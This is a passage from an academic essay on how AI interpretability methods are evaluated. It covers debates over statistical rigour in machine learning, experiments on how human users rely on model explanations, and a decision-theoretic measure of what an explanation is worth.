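A few weeks later, a statistician responded on Andrew Gelman's blog. Working from a summary on Twitter, he criticised LeCun for a remark that seemed to ignore how researchers design clinical trials. A reader objected that LeCun had described trials in stages, with animal tests first and rules for stopping early. In the rest of his response, the statistician granted that machine learning beats classical methods at prediction when the signal is strong, and that nobody needs interpretability where data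 are free and practically unlimited, as in the game of Go. Where each new observation costs money or harms someone, a person who can't interpret a model can't check whether its predictions make sense.

LeCun's comparison with medicine is a poor reason to neglect statistics. A clinical trial measures a drug's effect against a control group and allows for chance, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends roughly the same treatment for explanations. LeCun was defending opaque models that people have tested, so his argument doesn't extend to untested explanations of those models.

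In a separate dispute about theory at the same conference, Ali Rahimi of Google said that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced, 2017). LeCun called this insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, arguing that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. That is a reason to tolerate methods nobody fully understands when people can see whether they work, as they can with an engine. It applies less well to explanations of models, because a wrong explanation can look just like a right one.

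### Progress without error bars

In the summer of 2025, some NeurIPS reviewers complained online about papers without proper error bars. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, attacked the checklist that authors must attach to each submission. The 2021 version had one line on statistics, about whether authors had reported error bars, for instance across random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run). The 2023 version added statistical significance. By 2024 the checklist also covered the source of variation behind each error bar, how it was calculated and the assumptions made.

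Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the original question was reasonable, because some results are stable and others vary wildly from run to run. He called the rest arbitrary rules for approval and said nobody had explained how they improve papers. One of his examples was AIME, a 15-question mathematics test that researchers give to language models. A model that answers nine correctly has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so its score only roughly predicts how it would do on similar questions. Recht replied that a machine that solves even one such problem is interesting, and that anyone can read 15 answers.

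Soon afterwards he argued more broadly that nobody would have built anything if machine learning researchers had obeyed classical inference (significance tests, error bars and similar guarantees about unseen data). He thought its rules had been misleading as well as unnecessary. Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* gives an example. According to statistical theory, test data should have been locked away. Practitioners did the opposite, and the field still made real progress by competing on the benchmarks.

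Recht credits that progress to what the Stanford statistician David Donoho calls frictionless reproducibility. Donoho's *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) describes three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can run immediately, and setting challenges. A challenge consists of a public dataset, a task with a fixed scoring method, and a leaderboard. With all three practices in place, a researcher can re-run a rival's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something and post a new score. If an improvement isn't real, the people who try to build on it will soon notice. Recht therefore wants conferences to require open code, data and models, and little else. He finds it telling that NeurIPS asks authors how they calculated their error bars but lets them withhold their code. He attributes this leniency about code to the many papers from private companies.

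The history supports the claim that machine learning could advance without much classical inference. It doesn't show that openness was the main cause, since computing power also grew enormously over the same period, as Donoho describes. It also doesn't show that error bars would have slowed researchers down. Donoho accepts that a set of random tweaks can win a close competition through noise alone, and he relies on other researchers to find out afterwards which advances last.

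### Explanations have no answer key

That arrangement depends on labelled data. A bank learns whether its prediction was right when the customer repays her loan or defaults, but no later event shows whether an explanation such as "income mattered most" was right. Donoho says that a field with shared data and code but no challenge, such as exploratory data analysis, lacks a defined task. Much of interpretability fits that description.

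Re-running the code doesn't make up for the lack of known answers. Shared code exposes bugs and undisclosed choices, but if the method produces artefacts, re-running it will produce them again. For example, anyone who repeated the uncorrected analysis of the dead salmon's scan would find the same active voxels.

Researchers can sometimes test a method on data in which they have planted the correct answer. Donoho describes a challenge for methods that look for subgroups of patients in drug trials. The organisers generated artificial patients from models whose true subgroups they knew, and more than 100 competitors tried to recover those subgroups. Researchers could test circuit discovery methods in the same way on networks with hand-written circuits, although a method that finds planted circuits may still fail to find those a network learned in training.

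A researcher can also restate an explanation as a prediction about an experiment, such as "cutting this connection will make the network choose the wrong verb". She can then test the prediction on the network as often as she likes, including on sentences she didn't use to find the connection. Recht's preferred tools work well for such claims, and a leaderboard would be feasible.

Several explanations may fit equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting equations may fit almost equally well. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. This doesn't harm prediction and can even help, because averaging many such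 models often improves accuracy, but averaging two incompatible accounts of how a network chooses a verb doesn't produce a better account.

David Cox raised another limitation of held-out data in his comment on Breiman's article. People often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data. Robert Kass, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, accepts in *The Two Cultures* (2021) that test data can stand in for new cases in much of business and technology, but he calls the same assumption "staggeringly strange" in most of science, where a finding has to hold up in different experiments. An explanation of how a network works is usually a scientific claim of this kind, because people want to rely on it for unfamiliar inputs.

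Judging models by their predictions doesn't prevent mistakes, even in research that aims to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan (2021), in *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, studied research on civil wars, a field that had turned from explanatory statistics to predictive accuracy. They describe findings that other researchers could not reproduce after correcting the errors.

### The objections to significance tests

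Jessica Hullman asked in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* why some machine learning researchers dismiss calls to report uncertainty. A commenter called Anoneuoid gave two reasons, and Recht later said he agreed with Anoneuoid.

One reason researchers set significance tests aside is that they already know the null hypothesis is false. Two different models never perform identically, so testing for a difference mainly measures whether the sample was large enough to detect one. The same is largely true of trained and random networks, because training is bound to change something. With enough data, a probe will show a significant difference between them, however small, and the researcher still has to judge whether it is big enough to matter. The objection is weaker when a researcher screens thousands of autoencoder features for a link with the word "mortgage",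 because most may have practically none and she needs some way to separate those from the rest.

Some claims need no statistical test. If the bank changes only the postcode in an applicant's file and her score changes, that single run proves the model uses postcodes. Recht's claim about a machine that solves one hard problem is of the same kind. But a claim that postcodes usually matter more than income is about a population of customers, so one applicant's result can't establish it.

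Anoneuoid's other reason is that systematic error is often much larger than sampling error. A benchmark may use a different programming language, prompt or set of tools from the one a reader cares about. An error bar doesn't account for these differences, but it makes the result look rigorous. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Houlsby, Metzler and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence of such an error, since just choosing different benchmark tasks could considerably change the relative performance of algorithms.

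Among statisticians, Kass similarly writes that statistical uncertainty is typically smaller than all the other uncertainties in a scientific investigation combined, and Cox said that formal intervals often give a lower bound on the real uncertainty. In the two-entry credit model, the attributions depended on how the researcher filled in an unknown entry, and no amount of data would settle that choice.

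An explanation can therefore be wrong even if its error bar is narrow. But because the error bar gives a lower bound on the total error, a wide one can be enough to reject the explanation. For example, the bank's sample of 100 customers was too small to justify ranking income above debt, whatever other errors there were.

Hullman replied to Anoneuoid that authors routinely present a method as superior after testing it in a few settings, and asked what would restrain them if better reporting of uncertainty wouldn't. Recht's answer, openness, is a good one when others can check the claim by running the code. Gelman took a middle position in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025). He considered the NeurIPS checklist absurdly bureaucratic, but didn't think a bad checklist showed that statistics is a set of arbitrary rules. For example, he finds preregistration valuable but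 wouldn't make it compulsory.

### Structure too striking to be noise

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, who study the inner workings of language models at the AI company Anthropic, give a different reason, specific to interpretability. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), they argue that a young science doesn't yet know what to measure. A significance test helps researchers choose between hypotheses they have already listed. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, and no test comparing the listed sources would have revealed the omission.

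They also distrust summary statistics, because very different datasets can have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. In their own group's work, a new way of training sparse autoencoders looked promising on such statistics until they inspected the features and realised that the statistics were misleading. Error bars would not have helped, because the statistics measured the wrong quantity. Heap and colleagues found the same fault in the scores for autoencoder descriptions when they used random networks.

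Olah and Jermyn look for evidence in what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too intricate to be noise or an artefact of the instrument. Robert Hooke needed no p-value when he saw cells through a microscope, and it wouldn't have mattered if he had looked at hundreds of uninteresting specimens first. Their neural network example is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which some neurons respond to curves and the weights connecting those neurons form an orderly pattern.

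This reasoning is safe when chance is very unlikely to produce the pattern in any of the places a researcher looks. If chance produces it in any one place with probability p, and she looks in N places, the probability that it turns up somewhere by chance is at most N × p. If she looks at a million neurons and p is one in a trillion, that limit is one in a million, so her best example alone is strong evidence that the pattern isn't due to chance. If p is one in ten thousand, she should expect about 100 such patterns from chance alone. But a researcher who judges by eye doesn't know p, and the patterns she finds may be far less striking than Hooke's cells.

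Noise is also only one alternative explanation. Olah and Jermyn point out that some saliency maps look highly structured because the original image is, and say such cases need a further argument or experiment. The weights between curve detectors are convincing partly because no image is involved, and an untrained network's weights are random. Autoencoder features are less convincing on sight, because researchers interpret them by reading passages of text, which has plenty of structure of its own. By Olah and Jermyn's standard, then, a researcher should check whether a random network gives equally tidy features. She could do that by inspection too, ideally without knowing which network each feature came from.

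### Searching for the best result

Most findings in interpretability come from a search, and few are as clear as a cell under a microscope. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 neurons on 100 customers, 50 who defaulted and 50 who repaid, to see which neuron best separates the two groups. Even if every neuron does no better than a coin toss, the best one will classify about 66 customers correctly, but it would classify only about 50 of 100 new customers correctly.

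The algorithmic culture already accepts the remedy, which is to choose the neuron using one set of customers and measure it on another. This requires no p-value, but it works here only because each customer has a known outcome. A researcher who picks the clearest of 1,000 saliency maps can apply the same settings to new images, but she has no labels to check whether the new maps are right.

Searches over settings are harder to spot. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, describes a colleague who spent three months trying to improve min-p, a method for generating text from language models. The paper that introduced min-p was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, another leading conference. The colleague found that he could make almost any method look like the best if he didn't control for how much he tuned each one. Efron had warned in his comment on Breiman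 that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put less effort into tuning the old ones.

*Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025) compares problems of this kind with P-hacking, in which a scientist tries different analyses until one reaches significance. Explanation methods offer many choices, including the layer, the number of features, the cut-off for a circuit and the value that replaces a hidden input. A researcher who tries several options and publishes the most sensible-looking diagram has searched for a result, even if she never thought of it that way.

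### Training and incentives

The evidence that habit matters is mostly anecdotal. Kass repeats a colleague's joke that statisticians take on problems with 10 parameters and try to get them right, while computer scientists take on problems with 10 million and try to get an answer. He also recalls asking a computer scientist and his student how they had fitted some brain data. They said they had used EM, an algorithm for calculating estimates. Kass would have said that they fitted their model by maximum likelihood and used EM to calculate the estimates. They had named an algorithm without saying what it was meant to calculate. Haufe and colleagues make a similar complaint about LIME.

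Hullman discussed computer scientists' habits in an earlier post, *The easygoing relationship between computer scientists and null hypothesis significance testing* (2022). One reader reported a common belief that enough data makes inference unnecessary. More data reduces sampling error, but it doesn't determine which of several explanations is right when they fit the data equally well.

Statisticians are partly to blame. Kass says their teaching makes students too cautious, afraid that colleagues will attack any flaw, and Gelman says rigid textbooks encourage people to see statistics as a set of arbitrary rules. Someone who learned statistics only this way might reject it without considering whether a comparison with random networks would be useful.

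Publishing incentives can both discourage and encourage the use of statistics. A researcher who finds that her method does no better than chance may have trouble publishing the result. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes a reputable venue for papers that challenge earlier work, which suggests that its authors consider the existing venues inadequate. But Olah and Jermyn observe that standard plots and summary statistics are easy to defend, because readers accept them as science even when the numbers mean little. A researcher might therefore add error bars to please reviewers without asking what they measure.

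### How often papers report uncertainty

The claim that machine learning researchers neglect statistics rests on little measurement. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data-modelling culture and 2% to the algorithmic one, but his figures describe statisticians rather than machine learning researchers, and Efron thought the 2% too low, at least around Stanford. In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, Biderman and Scheirer (2020) draw on their own experience to criticise a lack of statistical rigour in how researchers evaluate models. One reader of Hullman's 2025 post complained that every comparison of language models he saw gave a single score with no uncertainty. None of this evidence is a count of papers like the one Bennett and colleagues made for brain imaging.

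The NeurIPS checklist asks every author about error bars, so somebody could tally the answers by year. The tally would need careful interpretation, because an author who answers "yes" may have only repeated the training with new random seeds, which doesn't show how the result would change with new test questions or prompts. Those who answer "no" may have rejected error bars on principle, never learned to calculate them, or had money for only one training run.

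## Experiments with people who use explanations

On the human-factors view, understanding is a state of a person, so researchers have to measure it in people. A bank can prove that an attribution satisfies its definition, estimate its uncertainty and show that a random network doesn't produce the same one, all without learning whether the loan officer who reads it understands the model any better.

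Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, provided much of the theory for this view. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and concluded that explainable AI is ultimately "a human-agent interaction problem". He complained that most researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, even though the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will be useful to a layperson.

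One of his main findings is that people ask contrastive questions, about why one thing happened instead of another. The refused applicant might ask why the bank turned her down when it approved her sister, or why it turned her down this year after approving her last year. Those questions need different answers, even though her file and the model are the same. SHAP compares her with the average customer, which may not be the comparison she has in mind. People also expect one or two causes instead of a complete list, and a statistical generalisation rarely satisfies them unless they also learn its cause. Explaining is also social, because a good explainer takes account of what the listener already believes.

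These findings concern people explaining things to other people. Miller thinks users will expect something similar from machines, while Bordt and colleagues consider the resemblance superficial. Miller's review therefore provides hypotheses about explanations of models, and researchers still have to test those hypotheses on users.

### What to measure in a person

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of 97 papers, sorts what researchers measured into trust, understanding, usability and the performance of people working with an AI. For the experiments below, it helps to separate four outcomes.

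| Outcome | What the bank would measure |
|---|---|
| Simulatability | How often officers correctly predict the model's output for a new file |
| Decision accuracy | How often officers decide correctly on files whose outcome the bank already knows |
| Appropriate reliance | Whether officers follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong |
| Satisfaction | Whether officers say that they trust, like or understand the system |

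Accuracy and reliance can come apart. Suppose the model recommends approving or refusing each loan and is right in a share a of cases. An officer follows correct advice with probability r and wrong advice with probability w. Since there are only two options, she is right whenever she rejects wrong advice, so her accuracy is

a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Suppose a model's yes-or-no predictions are right 84% of the time, and a bank employee accepts 95% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. She is then right 88.6% of the time. If an explanation makes her a little more trusting, so that she accepts 96% of the correct predictions and 50% of the wrong ones, she is still right 88.6% of the time. The bank would see no change in accuracy, although she now accepts more of the model's mistakes.

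### Apartment prices

Wortman Vaughan and Wallach argue that researchers should test claims of understanding on specific people, and they had already helped to run such tests. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. Laypeople recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model.

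Everyone saw the same apartments, and everyone who was given a model saw the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model varied. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights (a "clear" model) or didn't (a "black box"). The first experiment had 1,250 participants, 252 of whom had no model. The participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each new apartment, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

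People with the clear two-feature model were much better at guessing its predictions, by about 0.9 standard deviations on a rough conversion from the test statistic. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people with the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5), even though participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but it appeared again, at about 0.3, in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

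The other unusual apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. For this apartment, people with a clear model and people with a black-box model did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction, though an unplanned analysis found that those with a clear model estimated the price less accurately. The evidence that transparency makes mistakes harder to notice therefore depends heavily on one invented apartment.

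In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a clear model then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the odd combination of rooms, and the disadvantage of the clear model essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people busy reading weights had overlooked the bathrooms. If so, the bank could reduce the problem by changing what officers see and when they see it, without changing the explanation method.

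### Data scientists and their tools

Laypeople may be the wrong audience for a table of weights, and Bordt and colleagues expect most explanations to help mainly experts. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people with some expertise, watching 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of two tools. One was SHAP, applied to a model built from many decision trees. The other displayed a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so users can read each curve off a chart.

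The model predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers had built six common problems into the data or the questions. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at 38. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed. On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38, admitted not knowing the reason, and decided it made sense because the chart clearly showed it.

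Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and machine learning practitioners. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names to make the least important features appear the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly less willing to deploy it or more likely to voice a suspicion about it. Across all groups, only 18.3% gave the model a low rating for readiness.

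Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a tutorial available. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users. More experienced participants were less inclined to accept the rearranged charts, which somewhat supports the idea that expertise helps, but working with machine learning was evidently not enough.

### Predicting the AI and making a decision

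Simulatability is popular with researchers because it is easy to measure, but in the apartment experiments it predicted little about how people used the model. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether results from such proxies carry over to decisions.

Participants saw photographs of meals and answered questions about the meals' fat content. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what a simulated AI would say. In the decision task, 102 people made their own judgements about the meals, most of them with recommendations from the AI. Some explanations were examples of similar meals, and others listed the ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised. Each person who received explanations saw both kinds.

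| | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Decision task: preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A researcher who ran only the proxy task would have concluded that the two kinds of explanation were equally effective and that users liked examples better. In the decision task, people preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients, even though examples made them better at catching the AI's errors.

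Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from mental effort. Someone predicting the AI's answer must study the explanation, while someone judging a meal can skim or ignore it. In a further study, 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, and most preferred examples, as people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay closer attention. Interviews have the same problem, because an officer who explains her reasoning to a researcher may not be reasoning as she usually does.

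### People and AI as a team

Participants in the decision task did better with explanations than with recommendations alone (74% against 68%), and several earlier experiments had also found that explanations helped. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those earlier experiments was usually so accurate that people would have done best by copying it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, people with an AI 75% and the AI alone 87%. In such a setting, anything that makes people more likely to follow the AI can appear to improve their judgement.

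Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening out many of them, had about 100 per condition. The workers judged whether beer and book reviews were favourable, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, others saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and the rest saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases chosen by LIME or by an expert. For the logic questions, the explanation was a short argument written by an expert.

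On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw an explanation of the answer reached 88%. With about 100 people in each group, the 95% interval for the effect of the explanation runs from roughly 2.5 points worse to 0.5 points better, which rules out any sizeable benefit on this task. Explanations did not significantly improve results on the other tasks either, and those written by experts did no better.

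On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out in the average. On book reviews, though, an explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious. Bansal and colleagues also tried giving reasons for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases. That helps only if they can work out the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

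### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work mostly supports the finding that explanations change how much people rely on an AI more readily than they improve decisions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had an AI with explanations did better than people with no help, in comparisons covering 4,589 participants. They did only slightly better than people who had an AI without explanations, in comparisons covering 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small average gain may be too high.

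*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made predictions about census and student data with help from an AI, under four explanation conditions. The condition had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44) but affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), accounting for about 3% of the variation in reliance. Reliance didn't keep rising as the wording became more persuasive, and it seemed to taper off when the text became extreme. The effect on reliance is small and its p-value is not especially low, but the pattern resembles the one that Bansal and colleagues found with highlighted words.

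Buçinca and colleagues' ranking of the two kinds of explanation has not generalized. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues (2023). When the AI was confident but wrong, people followed it more often with example-based explanations than with explanations based on features or rules, the reverse of the result for meals. Haag found no significant effect of explanation type across studies. These findings make it harder to recommend any one format and strengthen Buçinca and colleagues' case for testing each system on the decision it is meant to support.

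In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether a more faithful explanation produces better understanding, an assumption behind most tests without people. They invented both the data and the classifier so that they could control faithfulness exactly. Their 200 participants saw line graphs with a highlighted stretch and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each graph A or B. The highlight overlapped the stretch that determined the label by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Participants had 20 practice graphs with feedback and then 20 test graphs without it.

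Participants predicted less accurately when explanations scored 70% for faithfulness than when they scored 100%, and no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Raising a method's faithfulness score from 85% to 100% might therefore make little difference to its users, though a larger experiment could still find a benefit.

Even with perfect explanations, only some participants did well, and less correct explanations mainly reduced how many did. An average is misleading here. If half the participants score 95% and half are guessing at 50%, the mean is 72.5%, even though nobody scores near that. Some people also predicted the AI's labels accurately but named the wrong pattern when asked what it used, so simulatability doesn't guarantee that someone can state the rule. Participants' reports of their own understanding matched their performance only when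 the explanations were fully correct.

Some benefits of explanations may also take longer than a single session to appear. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that explanations could improve people's own judgement over time by directing their attention to the features that matter. But Baer and colleagues cite an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues on classifying architectural styles, in which people who had worked with incorrect explanations did worse when they later worked alone.

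### Placebo explanations

Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, argue that explanations exist to meet society's needs, so only studies with users can establish their value. They analysed 607 papers that contained such studies, which most papers in the field do not. They report that most of the studies lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations, and that their participants and tasks were not much like those in real use.

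The measured benefit of an explanation depends on the baseline, which shows how people perform without it. In Buçinca and colleagues' decision task, people were right 46% of the time with no AI and 74% of the time with AI recommendations and explanations. Most of that gain came from the recommendations, because people who saw them without explanations were right 68% of the time.

A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no information about the particular decision. For a loan file, it might be "The model compared the entries in this file with those of past customers", which is true of every file. It controls for the effects of having something to read. Officers may find any explanation reassuring, assume that a system with explanations is well made, or slow down and look at the file more carefully. Suppose the bank tried all three arrangements and got these results.

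| What officers see with the recommendation | Follow correct advice | Follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 85% | 40% |
| Placebo explanation | 90% | 50% |
| Real explanation | 92% | 50% |

The explanation's content accounts for two points of the seven-point rise in the use of correct advice. A meaningless sentence would have produced the other five, along with all the extra errors. Without the placebo group, the bank would credit the content with the whole rise. The placebo serves the same purpose as the random network in a probing experiment.

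Kaur and colleagues' rearranged charts were close to a placebo, but a true placebo contains no information about the model, and these contained false information. A false explanation tests whether people notice that something is wrong. It can also do harm, so a real explanation may get better results than a false one without helping people. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 60-person study by Nourani and colleagues (2019) in which meaningless explanations made it harder for people to judge how well the AI performed.

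### Statistics for experiments with people

An experiment with users also produces an estimate from a sample, so the human-factors view can't replace the statistical one. People vary more than repeated runs of a program do.

Sample size is the most obvious concern. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the 5% level, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each of two groups. The effect of transparency on correcting the invented apartment's price was about 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size takes around 400 people per group, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had about 500. In Buçinca and colleagues' decision task, 19 people saw recommendations without explanations and 65 saw them with explanations, so the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

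Researchers must also treat people, rather than answers, as the independent observations. Those 84 participants gave 24 answers each, or 2,016 in all, and the published test of whether explanations improved accuracy (p = 0.02) appears to treat every answer as independent. Someone who knows about food will tend to be right often, so 24 answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of 24 people. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of only 0.1, the variance of an average over 24 of them is 1 + 23 × 0.1 = 3.3 times as large as it would be if they were independent. The p-value would then be about 0.2. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but the same method of analysis would lead to the same error. Their finding about catching the AI's mistakes is more secure, because the test compares each person with herself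 and uses a sample size of 65 people.

Researchers who run experiments with people can also choose among many results to report. Kaur and colleagues preregistered eight outcomes with five comparisons each, for a total of 40 tests. About two of these would pass at the 5% level by chance. They did not correct for this, though one result, the lower confidence in the model among people with rearranged charts, had a p-value small enough to survive even a strict correction. Preregistration at least lets readers see how many tests there were. Haag found that riskier studies report larger benefits, which suggests that such precautions affect what the literature appears to show.

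Poor reporting makes all this harder to check. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found weak methods in many user studies and called for standard reporting guidelines. Copying a flawed design can also make a result look well replicated, and *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) criticized researchers for reusing questionable protocols from earlier work.

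### Explanations that people like but that are false

Haufe and colleagues warned that people may accept a wrong explanation because it sounds familiar, and experiments support this. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much when the explanations hid its bias as when they revealed it. A developer who chose explanations by asking users which they trusted would have chosen the misleading ones.

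This is a strong reason not to use trust or satisfaction as the measure of success. It is a weaker objection to measuring decisions, because an experimenter can include cases in which she knows the AI is wrong and count how many people catch the errors. Bansal and colleagues detected the harm from persuasive explanations this way.

But good decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Suppose that the bank's model relies on postcodes and its explanations cite income instead. If officers already tend to approve people with high incomes, and those people usually repay, the false explanations might encourage good decisions for years. They would still mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the bank discriminates by neighbourhood. Testing faithfulness requires comparing the explanation with the model, which officers don't do when they make loan decisions. Baer and colleagues could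 vary faithfulness only because they had built the classifier and knew which stretch of the graph determined each label.

### When the users are researchers

Researchers who study circuits can test a claim about the network alone by intervening on the network. They don't need experiments with users for this, just as a biologist doesn't test a theory of the cell on hospital patients. Miller's argument doesn't apply to such claims, because he was mainly concerned with everyday explanations of particular events, not scientific theories.

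If a researcher says that her diagram helps researchers understand a network or find its faults, she is making a claim about people, and it is harder to leave them out of the evaluation. She can test the claim on researchers, without recruiting laypeople, by comparing the diagram with a baseline and perhaps a placebo diagram. Her own confidence that she understands the diagram is poor evidence. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists felt sure of their charts but missed more than half of the planted problems.

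## Testing explanations by the decisions and tasks they improve

An explanation might make a bank's loan officers only slightly more accurate because the explanation is poor, because the officers read it carelessly, or because the files contain too little information for anyone to do much better. The bank can't tell which from an experiment with the officers unless it knows how large the gain could have been. Guo and colleagues propose calculating how well a perfect decision-maker would do on the same task and judging the officers' gain against that.

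### The decision, the payoff and the information

The researcher first specifies the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a payoff u(a, s) for taking action a when the state is s. For the bank, the actions are approving and refusing, the states are "will repay" and "will default", and the payoff might be 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. She also needs past cases that show how the available information V relates to the state.

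An ideal decision-maker knows all these probabilities. She sees V, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Her average score is

R(V) = E[ max over a of E[ u(a, s) | V ] ]

where the inner average is over the states that remain possible after she has seen V, and the outer average is over everything she might see. If she knows nothing about the individual case, she can only choose the best single action for all cases, and her score is R(∅).

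Guo and colleagues define three quantities. In the table, X stands for the features of the case, such as the applicant's file, and H for the decisions people make without an explanation.

| Quantity | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R(X) − R(∅) | The most an ideal decision-maker could gain from the details of individual cases |
| Human-complementary value | R(X) − R(H) | How much of the information in X people's own decisions leave unused |
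| Behavioural value | People's average payoff with the explanation, minus their average without it | What the explanation changed in practice |

The theoretic value measures how much room for improvement a task offers, so it is the same whether people see SHAP, LIME or no explanation. Guo and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a researcher can calculate the value before recruiting participants and drop a task on which no explanation could help much.

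In an invented example, 65% of the bank's applicants would repay, so approving everyone is right 65% of the time. Officers who read the files are right 70% of the time, and an ideal decision-maker with the same files would be right 80% of the time. Adding explanations raises the officers' accuracy to 72%, a gain of 2 points out of a possible 10. If the ideal decision-maker were right only 73% of the time, the same 2 points would be two-thirds of the possible gain, and the bank would have little reason to look for a better explanation.

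These fractions also need error bars. With 1,000 independent decisions in each group, the 95% interval for the 2-point gain runs from about −2 to 6 points, or from a small loss to 60% of the possible gain.

### Why an ideal decision-maker gains nothing

In the invented example, the ideal score is 80% with or without the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that this holds for any explanation Z that a fixed procedure computes from the features X and the model's prediction Ŷ, as SHAP and LIME do in their account. Once the ideal decision-maker knows X and Ŷ, Z can have only one value, so seeing it rules nothing out:

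p(s | X, Ŷ, Z) = p(s | X, Ŷ)

Her beliefs about the state stay the same, and so do her best action and her score. The prediction is also redundant if X includes everything the model used, because she already knows how the features relate to repayment and can work out the odds herself.

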